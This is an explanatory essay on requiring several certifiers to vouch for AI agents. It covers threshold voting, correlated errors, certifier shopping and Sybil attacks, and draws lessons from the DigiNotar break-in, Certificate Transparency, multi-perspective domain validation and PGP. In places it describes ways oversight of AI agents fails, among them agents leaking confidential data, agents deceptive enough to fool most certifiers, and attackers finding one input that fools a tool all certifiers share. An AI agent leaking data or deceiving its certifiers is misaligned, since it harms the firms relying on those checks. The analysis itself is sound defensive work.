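# Using several certifiers instead of one to vouch for AI agents

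## What a second and third certifier can add

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or firm with little supervision. It reads documents, calls other software, places orders, and increasingly deals with agents that belong to other owners. It cannot look inside those agents, and their owners have an incentive to describe them favourably. Buyers of other things have long dealt with this problem by turning to third parties. A certifier examines a website, bond, factory or AI agent and states whether it meets a requirement, and others rely on that statement instead of repeating the examination. One certifier's failure can therefore mislead everyone who relied on it. A buyer can spread this risk by requiring approval from several certifiers, letting users vouch for one another, or giving more weight to certifiers with a good record.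 The benefit depends mainly on how often the certifiers are wrong about the same cases.

A manufacturer's purchasing agent might want a price for a new component. To get a useful one, it must send a supplier's agent confidential drawings and sales forecasts. A certifier has certified that the supplier's agent will not pass on customers' data, and the purchasing agent must decide whether to send the files. CCTI, a new British research centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure, describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer's agent cannot check a supplier's claims because the records behind them are confidential. CCTI hopes that cryptographic proofs will one day settle such questions without an intermediary, but for now somebody has to vouch for the supplier's side.

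An attestation is a certifier's signed statement about one subject. The relying party is whoever acts on the attestation, which here is the manufacturer, through its agent. The supplier's agent counts as bad if it would leak the data and good otherwise. A certifier makes a false pass when it approves a bad agent and a false refusal when it rejects a good one.

Certificates of roughly this kind are already on sale. One is AIUC-1, which a venture-backed startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says AIUC-1 assesses safeguards against data leakage, among other things. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined AIUC in offering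 an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

A single certifier can let the manufacturer down in four ways:

- Mistake. The certifier tested the agent honestly but never tried the situation in which it leaks.
- Theft of the signing key. A certifier signs attestations with a secret cryptographic key, and relying parties check the signature against a matching public one. A thief who has the secret key can sign an attestation for any agent at all, and the purchasing agent's check will succeed.
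- Corruption. The certifier approves an agent it knows to be bad, for money or under pressure.
- Disappearance. The certifier goes bankrupt or offline, so that nobody can renew a certificate or find out whether an old one still holds.

Unlike the other failures, a certifier's disappearance mostly hurts good suppliers. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the infrastructure for trade between AI agents, distinguishes this harm from the harm of approving bad work, because a verifier that never approves bad work may still be unavailable or too expensive, and then honest providers cannot get paid.

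### Counting approvals

The simplest way to use several certifiers is a threshold (k-of-n) rule, which accepts a subject when at least k of the n certifiers approve it. With three certifiers, the manufacturer can require one, two or all three approvals.

A k-of-n rule survives k − 1 thefts, because a thief has to steal k keys, and n − k disappearances, because it keeps working as long as k certifiers remain. Those two numbers always add up to n − 1. With three certifiers, 3-of-3 tolerates two thefts but stops working when one certifier goes offline, 1-of-3 tolerates two disappearances but no thefts, and 2-of-3 tolerates one of each. But once a thief holds one key under 2-of-3, an honest mistake by either of the other two certifiers is enough to let a bad agent through.

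Suppose each certifier passes a bad agent with probability 0.10 and refuses a good one with probability 0.05. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent, meaning that one certifier's error on an agent doesn't make another's more likely.

If one approval is enough, a bad agent is rejected only when all three certifiers catch it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so 27.1% of bad agents get in. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a bad agent needs at least two mistaken approvals. Exactly two certifiers can err in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and all three err with probability 0.001, so 2.8% of bad agents get in. If all three must approve, 0.1% get in.

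False refusals, by contrast, become more common as the rule requires more approvals. Under the any-one rule, a good agent is turned away only if all three certifiers wrongly refuse it, which happens about 0.01% of the time. Under 2-of-3, this rises to 0.7%. Under 3-of-3, a single wrong refusal is enough, so 14.3% of good suppliers lose the business, nearly three times as many as with one certifier.

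The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, gave the general formula while studying how firms approve projects. If each of n members independently approves with probability a, the chance of at least k approvals is

h(k, n, a) = Σ C(n, j) · aʲ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. With a = 0.10 it gives the false passes above. With a = 0.95 it gives the share of good agents accepted, and the remainder are false refusals. The formula requires the same error rates for every member as well as independence.

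In their results, a larger panel is more lenient if the number of approvals required stays the same. A 2-of-4 rule passes 5.2% of bad agents, compared with 2.8% for 2-of-3. The best threshold therefore rises with the size of the panel, but by less than the number of members added. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 lowers both error rates, to 0.9% false passes and 0.1% false refusals.

For a panel of fixed size, the best k depends on what the two errors cost and how common bad agents are. If one in ten suppliers' agents is bad, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 is worthwhile only when a leak costs more than about 45 times as much as a lost deal. Many leaks surely do. A purchasing agent should probably require unanimity if it handles unreleased designs, but not if it orders office chairs.

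A manufacturer can also end up with the weakest of these rules without choosing it. If the supplier applies to three certifiers and shows only the approval, a manufacturer that accepts any recognised certificate is in effect using a 1-of-3 rule, and its false-pass rate is 27.1% instead of the 10% it expected. This is certifier shopping, in which the certified party chooses whichever certifier is most likely to approve it. If certifiers loosen their standards to win or keep such customers, the result is a race to the bottom, and the false-pass rate of each of those certifiers also rises above 10%.

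Counting three certifiers also assumes that the three names belong to three separate parties. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many apparently separate certifiers or reviewers. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. People who use several certifiers to avoid depending on one authority may therefore still need one to confirm that the certifiers are separate.

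### When the certifiers share a fault

Sah and Stiglitz remark that if evaluation cost nothing, an organisation could reach error-free decisions by continuing to add members. This depends on the members' evaluations being independent.

A common cause is a single fault that makes several certifiers wrong at once, such as a flaw in a test set, AI model, data source or software tool that they share. Suppose three certifiers test a supplier's agent with the same set of trial conversations, none of which covers the case where the agent writes customer data into a log that a subcontractor can read. All three will pass the agent. In the AIUC-1 scheme, the requirements are an obvious candidate for a common cause. Sensiba, an audit firm, evaluates agents against them and sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. BSI, the British standards company, audits operational controls under the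 same scheme. A supplier could hire both firms, and both could still miss a kind of leak that the requirements overlook.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) takes a model of backup systems that fail together from reliability engineering and applies it to an AI system and its auditors. The model works equally well for a panel of certifiers.

Let c be the probability that, for a given bad agent, the common cause operates. When it does, every certifier passes the agent. When it does not, each certifier still errs independently with some residual probability q. One certifier's total rate of false passes, p, is then

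p = c + (1 − c) · q.

If p stays at 0.10 and the common cause accounts for half of it, then c = 0.05. The other 0.05 must come from the 95% of cases in which the common cause is absent, so q = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526. Each certifier on its own is exactly as good as before.

Now require all n of them to approve. A bad agent gets through if the common cause operates, or if it does not and all n certifiers err separately:

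false passes = c + (1 − c) · qⁿ.

This rate is 10% for one certifier, 5.26% for two and 5.01% for three. As n grows, qⁿ approaches zero but c stays at 5%, so the rate cannot fall below 5%. A more lenient threshold cannot lower this floor either, because when the common cause operates, all n certifiers approve, which meets any threshold. For any k, the rate is c + (1 − c) · h(k, n, q), which is never below c.

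| Rule | False passes, independent errors | False passes, half from a common cause | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |

When certifiers err on the same agents, the unanimity rule weakens most. Its false passes rise fiftyfold, while those of the 2-of-3 rule double. The any-one rule improves, because there are fewer agents that at least one certifier misjudges.

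One certifier that doesn't share the common cause would reduce false passes more than any number of certifiers that do. If it had the same 10% error rate and were paired with one of the original three, requiring both to approve would cut false passes to 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove that, in general, such a pair allows fewer false passes than an unlimited panel of certifiers that share the cause, provided the product of the pair's error rates is below c.

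Half is a very high share by engineering standards. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an industrial safety standard that expects common causes to account for between 0.5% and 5% of failures in diverse electronic systems. But they also infer a share of about 46% from one measured panel of AI judges, so the example may not be far off for certifiers that rely on AI models. They concede that nobody can yet estimate such rates for particular shared components. The model also treats separate shared components as failing independently, which overstates c where two of them fail through the same mechanism.

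A common cause also changes which threshold is best. When one supplier's agent in ten was bad and errors were independent, unanimity was the right rule if a leak did more harm than 45 lost deals. With the common cause, it is never the right rule. If a leak does less harm than about 155 lost deals, 2-of-3 is better, and above that the manufacturer does best to send the data to nobody. This is because unanimous approval is now slightly weaker evidence than a split vote. A good agent is about 18 times as likely as a bad one to get exactly two approvals out of three, but only 17 times as likely to get all three, because the common cause can make all three certifiers approve a bad agent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that this can happen when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.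 That is true in this example, where false refusals are still independent. If half of the false refusals had a common cause as well, unanimity would again be the best rule for leaks as harmful as roughly 86 to 162 lost deals.

Li and Hai also tested the choice of threshold on committees of language models that checked facts, mathematics and code. Choosing k according to how harmful each kind of error is, and allowing for correlation, cut their measure of loss by about 16% compared with simple majority voting. About four fifths of that reduction came from weighing the harm and the rest from modelling the correlation. So a manufacturer that knows nothing about its certifiers' shared errors can still gain a good deal by considering how much a leak would harm it.

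Collusion, in which certifiers coordinate openly or tacitly on a report they know or suspect to be false, undermines the count of approvals just as a common cause of error does. Bribing certifiers one by one is harder. Sun and colleagues consider evaluators who each post a deposit and forfeit it if somebody proves that they approved bad work. A briber who needs k approvals must cover each evaluator's expected loss, so the bribes cost at least k times the deposit times the chance of a penalty. If two of three certifiers must approve, each deposit is $1 million and the chance of a penalty is 50%, that comes to $1 million. The manufacturer can raise the price by requiring larger deposits or more approvals. But a sensible attacker takes the cheaper route, and neither measure helps against one who finds a single input that fools a tool all the certifiers use.

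### Correlation and the effective number of certifiers

In practice a relying party will rarely know c. What somebody can measure, given a set of agents already known to be bad, is how often two certifiers pass the same one. The usual summary is the correlation r between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and, for certifiers with equal error rates, 1 when they always coincide. Errors are correlated when certifiers are wrong about the same subjects more often than chance would produce. For two certifiers with false-pass rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both pass a bad agent as

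p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

and with equal rates this reduces to p² + r · p(1 − p). It follows from the definition of correlation, so it needs no assumption about why the errors coincide. The first term is what chance alone would give, and the second is the excess. In the running example two certifiers both pass a bad agent 5.26% of the time, which makes r about 0.47.

The correlation matters even when the second certifier is better than the first. Gorbett and colleagues consider two certifiers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both certifiers pass a bad agent 0.5% of the time. If the worse certifier also makes every error the better one makes, both pass a bad agent 5% of the time, so the worse one adds nothing.

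For larger panels there is a well-known shortcut, which asks how many fully independent certifiers would give as much information as the correlated ones at hand. Take the fraction of n certifiers that pass a given bad agent. Statisticians measure how much such a fraction jumps about by its variance, which here is

(p(1 − p) / n) · (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent certifiers the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of certifiers:

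n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent certifiers approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. When r is 0.47, that limit is about 2.1. Three certifiers are then worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.9, and a hundred are worth about 2.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already derived the equivalent limit for sources of numerical estimates and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

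The shortcut holds if all certifiers have the same error rate. If their pairwise correlations differ, r is the average correlation. The ceiling applies only if r stays the same as the panel grows. Adding a certifier that uses different methods and data lowers r and raises the ceiling.

The effective number is also easy to misuse. It describes the variance of a vote share and can't be put back into the threshold formula as a number of certifiers. Anyone who took the ceiling of 2.1 and computed 0.10 to the power 2.1 would expect unanimity to let through about 0.8% of bad agents, but the true figure in the example is 5%. Majority rule can do even worse. Sun and colleagues give an upper bound on how often a majority errs for a given error rate and correlation. With these numbers, the bound for an unlimited panel is 21%, about twice the error of a single certifier. A panel could come close to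 that bound if one bad agent in five were deceptive enough to fool each certifier slightly more than half the time and the rest fooled nobody. Each certifier would then err about 10% of the time, while the majority of a very large panel would err on the whole fifth.

A measured correlation of 0.47 does not imply the 5% floor, which followed from a known c. Certifiers can err together without sharing any component, because some bad agents are harder to catch than others. Suppose each bad agent has its own probability of fooling any given certifier, close to zero for most agents and close to one for a few. If these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1/9 and 1, the error rate is again 10% and the correlation 0.47. The chance that all n certifiers pass a bad agent is then 1/(1 + 9n). That is 10% for one certifier and 5.3% for two, the same as with the common cause. It falls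 to 3.6% for three and 1.1% for ten, and continues towards zero as more are added. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same comparison on slightly different figures and conclude that error rates and pairwise correlations give only an upper bound on the floor.

Even without a floor, the decline is slow. Han (2026) explains in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that the bad cases that survive the early checks are the ones hardest to detect, so each further check faces harder cases than the last. Han gives an example in which each check passes 30% of wrong answers, the correlation is 0.3, half the answers are wrong to begin with, and no correct answer is ever refused. After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong once the correlation is accounted for, compared with 0.24% if the checks are assumed to be independent. After ten checks, assuming independence underestimates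 the share by a factor of about 3,000.

Adding certifiers also means rejecting more good suppliers. A manufacturer that required ten unanimous approvals to get wrong approvals down to 1.1% would turn away 40% of good suppliers, if wrong refusals are independent. Before accepting that loss, it would want to know whether its certifiers have a floor, a rate of wrong approvals that adding certifiers can't reduce. Studying certifiers in pairs can't settle this, because the two explanations give identical figures for one certifier and for two. Distinguishing them requires at least three certifiers to examine the same agents, including some that the investigator already knows are bad.

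## Website certificates: many authorities, any one of which is enough

Web browsers have relied on third-party certifiers since the 1990s, and they require only one to vouch for a site, which is the most lenient threshold possible. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a signed statement that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. The certifier that signs it is called a certification authority. Each browser or operating system comes with a root store, a list of authorities that its maker has approved. If any authority on the list signed the certificate and the site holds the matching secret key, the browser opens an encrypted connection. For an ordinary certificate, the authority has checked only that the applicant controls the domain name, so the certificate is not evidence that the applicant is honest or is a bank.

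The bank buys its certificate from one authority, but the browser doesn't know which one, so it would accept a certificate for the bank's name from any authority on the list. Someone who wants to impersonate the bank therefore has to deceive, hack or bribe only one authority, and can pick the weakest. As under any rule that needs only one approval, each authority added to the list gives an attacker another target. Marlinspike (2011), in *SSL And The Future Of Authenticity*, cited a scan of the internet that had found about 650 organisations able to sign certificates. A bank could not protect itself by choosing a careful one, because any of the others could also sign a certificate for its name.

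A single authority had not been popular either. Marlinspike, a security researcher, recalled that when there was only one, it could charge what it liked. Having many also helps when one disappears, since its customers can switch to another. But switching takes time, and a user who removed a large authority from their list of trusted authorities in the meantime would lose access to a large share of the secure web. Marlinspike concluded that authorities had little reason to remain trustworthy. He said the system lacked "trust agility", meaning that users can decide whom to trust and change their minds at any time.

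### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included ministries, lawyers and notaries. In 2011 an intruder took over its signing servers. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, described the attack in *Black Tulip* (2012).

The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, moved through the office network, and on 1 July reached the protected segment that held the signing servers. DigiNotar kept its secret keys in a separate hardware device, which staff unlocked with smartcards, so controlling a server was not enough to sign anything. But some servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required an unlocked key. The intruder could use these unlocked keys without removing them from the device. The first forged certificate dates from 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 forgeries, covering 53 names, and warned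 that the list was probably incomplete.

DigiNotar noticed the forged certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the forgeries it could find and called in an outside security firm, which reported one compromised signing server. By the end of July DigiNotar believed the incident was over, but the intruder had controlled all eight signing servers, and DigiNotar had missed a forged certificate valid for every address under google.com.

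In August somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google in Iran. The attacker probably planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, so that people looking for Gmail arrived at a fake site with a valid certificate. Fox-IT could estimate the scale because many browsers check with the authority that a certificate is still valid. Checks on the forged certificate came from 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. That count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never ran the check.

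The ordinary certificate check would not have exposed the attack. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum a warning that the Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome had an extra built-in rule about which certificates were acceptable for Google's sites, and the forged certificate broke it. Users of other browsers, or visitors to other companies' sites, did not have this protection.

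DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, but it could no longer establish which of its certificates were genuine, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which were stored on the compromised servers. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. On 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. Its customers then had to replace certificates that had been sound when they bought them. The Dutch tax administration was still using some in November, with extra security measures.

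Fox-IT also found that one of the intruder's scripts contained a signature seen after a break-in at another authority, Comodo, in March 2011. If the same person broke into both authorities, a rule requiring signatures from two authorities would have made the attack harder but perhaps not impossible.

### Convergence: letting users choose

Marlinspike presented an alternative, Convergence, in August 2011, while the attack in Iran was under way. It was an add-on for the Firefox browser that completely replaced the existing authorities, as Ristic (2011) explained in *Announcing launch of two Convergence notaries*. The user chose a set of notaries, which were servers run by different organisations in different parts of the internet. When a site presented a certificate, the add-on checked it with the notaries, which could connect to the site themselves to judge whether it was the right one. The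 user also chose whether one notary, a majority or all of them had to agree.

Convergence would probably have detected the Iranian attack, because notaries abroad would have received Google's real certificate. It offered less protection against an attacker positioned directly in front of a website, because every notary would receive the same forged certificate.

Google decided against building Convergence into Chrome. In the 2011 ImperialViolet blog post *Why not Convergence?*, Adam Langley praised the idea but predicted that 99.99% of Chrome users would never change the default settings. The default notaries would then handle nearly all the traffic, and Chrome would stop working whenever they did, so Google would end up running them itself. Google would then also receive queries about the secure sites people visited. Langley saw no good answer for servers inside company networks, which outside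 notaries cannot reach, or for public Wi-Fi login pages, which appear before the user has internet access.

This objection applies to any scheme that lets the relying party choose its certifiers. If nearly everyone keeps the defaults, whoever sets them chooses the panel, and several notaries that belong to one company can fail together.

Convergence never got far enough for anyone to find out. F5 DevCentral's *Convergence Replacement Throwdown* quotes Ristic, whose employer Qualys had sponsored four notary servers, as saying that the developers lost interest, a change in Firefox permanently broke the add-on, and Qualys eventually switched the servers off.

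### Certificate Transparency: making every certificate public

Certificate Transparency, the repair that succeeded, kept the authorities and the rule that any one of them can vouch for a website. Partly motivated by the DigiNotar break-in, it requires authorities to publish the certificates they sign so that domain owners can look for forgeries.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a near-final version to several public logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, the log operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically a day. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate, and the browser checks their signatures. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof of logging from at least two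 logs. Chrome also requires the logs to belong to at least two different operators, so a single dishonest operator can't help an attacker by signing the promise and then leaving the certificate out of the log.

The logs are append-only, meaning operators can add entries but can't alter or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The operator computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry does. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left, which it signs. Editing or removing any entry would change that final hash. When the log grows, the operator can use a short list of intermediate hashes to prove that the new version contains the old one intact, and anyone who kept the earlier signed hash can check the proof. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so those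 who watch the logs need to compare what they have received.

Log operators record certificates, false or genuine, without judging whether the applicant deserved them. The scheme therefore works only if somebody reads the entry for a false certificate and objects.

In September 2025, Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, discovered that a Croatian authority called Fina had issued twelve certificates for the network address 1.1.1.1 without its permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that translates domain names for millions of devices. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Anyone who held the matching secret key and could intercept traffic might have posed as Cloudflare's service to devices that trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did.

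More than eighteen months passed between the first certificate and the first public report, a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, but one remained valid from 24 May until 4 September 2025. The certificates were in public logs all this time. Cloudflare operates such logs and sells monitoring to its customers, yet it missed the entries because its alert system ignored certificates for numeric addresses and had no adequate filter for the huge number of legitimate certificates issued for Cloudflare's own names. The alerts were also so noisy that Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its domains.

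Even then, Cloudflare misclassified two reports submitted through its programme for security researchers. It began investigating on 3 September, after staff saw a message on a public mailing list. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, noted the same day that three of the certificates were still valid. Within two days, others in the discussion had found an apparently faulty Fina certificate for an address belonging to Oracle, and several for private network addresses or for names containing spaces. These had been just as easy to find earlier, but few people had been looking.

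Luck also played a part. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up domain names do not, so Fina's certificates could have worked in those programs without appearing in a log. Cloudflare now wants such programs to require logging too.

A log is most useful when somebody has both the knowledge and the motive to object. Cloudflare, for example, knows which certificates it ordered and wants any others revoked. Similarly, a public log of safety attestations for AI agents would let a certifier spot an attestation signed with its stolen key. The log would help much less with an undeserved approval, because the supplier of a leaky agent has no reason to complain about passing, and nobody else can tell from the log entry that the agent leaks.

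### Checking from several places at once

Another repair is meant to prevent authorities from signing false certificates. To check that an applicant controls a domain name, an authority usually gives the applicant a random value to publish on the website or in the domain's public records, and then looks for it there. The check has to run over an unprotected connection, because the site may not have a certificate yet.

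An attacker can exploit this by diverting the authority's request. The separate networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. These announcements are unsigned. If an attacker's network falsely announces that it can reach the block containing the bank's website, networks close to the attacker will often choose the false route, while the rest still send their traffic to the bank. If the authority's request follows the false route, it reaches the attacker's machine, which returns the expected value. The authority then signs, in good faith, a certificate that lets the attacker impersonate the bank's website.

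Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues report in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that criminals first used such attacks in 2022, to steal cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars. The remedy is to repeat the check from several distant places, called network perspectives. A local diversion will misdirect the checks from some of them, but checks from the others will reach the real bank and find no such value.

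Birge-Lee, Cimaszewski and colleagues at Princeton University trace the idea to their own 2017 demonstration of the attack. By 2020 Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, was using several perspectives for all of the roughly 1.5 million certificates it signed each day. The rest of the industry followed after a vote in the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules. All 22 authorities that voted on the forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) supported it, as did Apple, Google, Mozilla and Opera.

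The requirement is now part of the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026). Its section on *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* distinguishes the authority's primary perspective from its remote ones. Any two perspectives must be at least 500 km apart. Perspectives may not share stored answers to domain-name lookups, because an attacker who corrupted one answer could mislead them all. Since March 2026, the remote perspectives that agree with the primary one must also lie in the regions of at least two internet address registries.

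An authority with two to five remote perspectives may issue a certificate if one of them disagrees. With six or more, two may disagree. The minimum number has risen in steps:

| From | Remote perspectives required | Must agree with the primary one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | None; the authority may issue anyway |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 |
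| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 |

An authority with five remote perspectives needs four to agree, and so does an authority with six. Adding a sixth perspective therefore makes the rule more lenient, as Sah and Stiglitz's result about larger panels predicts. An attacker who can fool four of the five will still succeed, and one who can fool only three might now succeed by fooling the sixth as well. The change also means fewer failed checks for honest applicants. DigiCert, a large commercial authority, scheduled a move to six perspectives for 1 December 2026.

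### How many attacks it stops

Cimaszewski and colleagues measured the protection for about a million domains that used Let's Encrypt. They made 31 billion domain-name queries over four months to find every server an attacker could target, then simulated attacks from 1,000 randomly chosen networks. For each domain, they computed resilience, the share of networks that could not obtain a false certificate by announcing the same block of addresses as the victim.

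With a single perspective, the median domain had a resilience of 76%. With the arrangement Let's Encrypt used at the time, a primary perspective and three remote ones of which one could disagree, it was 88.6%. So the share of networks able to carry out the attack fell by about half. The researchers then looked for the best places to add more:

| Remote perspectives | One may disagree | All must agree |
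|---|---|---|
| The original three | 88.6% | 96.5% |
| Five, the new ones from the same cloud company | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Five, the new ones from other cloud companies | 97.5% | 99.3% |

The rules will require five remote perspectives, with one allowed to disagree, from 15 December. Using other cloud companies for the two additional perspectives cuts the share of successful attackers from 5.4% to 2.5%. Data centres of one company tend to exchange traffic with the same neighbouring networks, so false routes often reach them together. On average, two Amazon data centres shared 34% of these neighbours, while an Amazon and a Google data centre shared 10%. The Forum's rules require the perspectives to be far apart and spread across regions, but not to be hosted by different cloud companies.

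The regional rule does fix a weakness that the researchers found at Let's Encrypt. Two of its three remote perspectives were in the United States and the third was in Frankfurt. One of the three was allowed to disagree, so the check could pass with only the two American perspectives agreeing, even when only Frankfurt reached the real site. Agreement between two perspectives in the same region is no longer enough.

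Requiring every perspective to agree would be safer still. Even with the original three perspectives, this rule did better than using five from one cloud company and allowing one to disagree. But it also rejects more honest applicants, often because a recent change to a domain's records hasn't yet reached every part of the internet.

The percentages probably overstate the protection somewhat, because most real attackers do not operate from random networks. When Cimaszewski and colleagues simulated attacks from 13 networks with a history of diverting traffic, median resilience was 39% with one perspective and 69% with several. Adding one more perspective raised it to 84.6%.

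An attacker can also defeat all the perspectives together by announcing a smaller block of addresses within the bank's block. Networks prefer the more specific route, so traffic from almost everywhere can end up with the attacker. This is a common cause in the sense of the previous section, so adding perspectives doesn't help. The researchers left such attacks out of their main figures because they are easy to notice and other defences exist, including signed records of which network may announce which addresses. However, they estimated that only 29% of the domains were immune to these attacks without separate monitoring.

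More fundamentally, all the perspectives serve the same authority. Cimaszewski and colleagues assume that the authority is honest, that it controls its perspectives and that its software has no faults. DigiNotar's intruder could issue certificates without passing any check, and Fina issued its test certificates without properly checking who controlled 1.1.1.1. Checking from five remote perspectives would not have helped in either case unless the signing system enforced the results. The bank's customers still depend on the weakest authority in their browser's list. Authorities may also come to share a component, since Open MPIC offers them open-source software for the checks (*What is MPIC?*). The software makes the checks easier to adopt, but a flaw in it could affect every authority that uses it.

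### Removing an authority from the list

A website owner who wants a certificate quickly and cheaply gains little from a strict authority, since lax ones can still sign for the same name. Browser makers discourage lax standards by choosing which authorities their browsers trust on behalf of users. An authority that a major browser no longer trusts would find few buyers for its certificates. A later section covers whether competition lowers certifiers' standards in general.

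For a long time, this threat was hard to carry out against a large certificate authority. In 2015, Symantec had signed just under a third of the certificates on the web. Two years later, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, after concluding that the company and its partners had issued thousands of them without proper checks. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, and Chrome finished phasing out its trust in Symantec's certificates in 2018.

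Browser makers have since found a gentler method: rejecting an authority's new certificates while still accepting its old ones. Chrome and Mozilla did this to Entrust in November 2024 because of doubts about its compliance with security standards. According to Cloudflare, Entrust then arranged to supply certificates through another authority, SSL.com. A company removed from the list can therefore keep its customers if an approved authority signs the certificates.

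In May 2025 Google announced the same treatment for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) explains that Chrome keeps an authority only if its value to users exceeds the risk of including it. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* (2025) gives the cut-off as the end of 31 July 2025, and certificates from before then continued to work. Chrome applies the cut-off using the timestamps from the public logs, as described in CyberInsider's *Google to drop trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates in Chrome*, so an authority can't escape it by backdating a new certificate. This provides some of the agility Marlinspike wanted, although the browser maker makes the choice, not the user.

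Browsers sometimes remove an authority's root certificates for reasons other than punishment. Chrome was due to drop three of DigiCert's roots, the master certificates from which an authority's other certificates derive their validity, on 1 July 2026. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* attributes this to a rule that authorities must keep separate roots for websites. DigiCert itself remained on Chrome's list, and certificates already issued under the three roots stayed valid until they expired.

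This form of discipline gives a few organizations a great deal of power. Google makes Chrome and also runs a certificate authority, so it can exclude its competitors. Google's decisions also apply only to software that uses its list. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices had never trusted Fina by default, so they would have rejected the certificates for 1.1.1.1. Microsoft had Fina on its list and blocked the certificates only after Cloudflare raised the alarm.

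## The PGP web of trust: users vouching for each other's keys

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann developed in the early 1990s, let any user act as a certifier. Each user also chose which certifiers to trust, whereas browser makers make that choice for their users. In the 1992 manual for version 2.0, Zimmermann predicted that people would collect signatures on their keys from others and pass them on with the key, expecting any recipient to trust at least one or two of the signers. He predicted that this would produce a "decentralized fault-tolerant web of confidence for all public keys", which became known as the web of trust. PGP and other programs, notably the free GnuPG, now follow the OpenPGP standard.

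### How GnuPG decides whether to accept a key

A PGP user makes two separate judgements about other people. The first is whether a key really belongs to the person named on it. A user who is satisfied that it does, ideally after meeting the person, can sign the key, and the signature is then distributed with it. The second is how carefully that person checks other people's keys. A user can be certain that a key belongs to a friend and still think the friend would sign any key without checking it. PGP users call someone who vouches for keys an introducer, and each user can rate an introducer as fully trusted, marginally trusted or not trusted. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) explains that these ratings stay on the user's own computer.

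By default, GnuPG accepts a key if the user has signed it, if one fully trusted introducer has signed it, or if three marginally trusted introducers have. An introducer's signature counts only if GnuPG has already accepted the introducer's own key, and the chain from the user to the new key may have at most five steps. Users can change these numbers.

Suppose Anna wants to write to Paul, a journalist she has never met. She searches a key server, a public directory of keys, and finds a key with Paul's name and email address. Ben, Carla and David have signed it. Anna has met all three, signed their keys and rated each of them as marginally trusted, so GnuPG accepts Paul's key. It would not accept the key with only two of these signatures. If she had rated Ben as fully trusted, his signature alone would have been enough.

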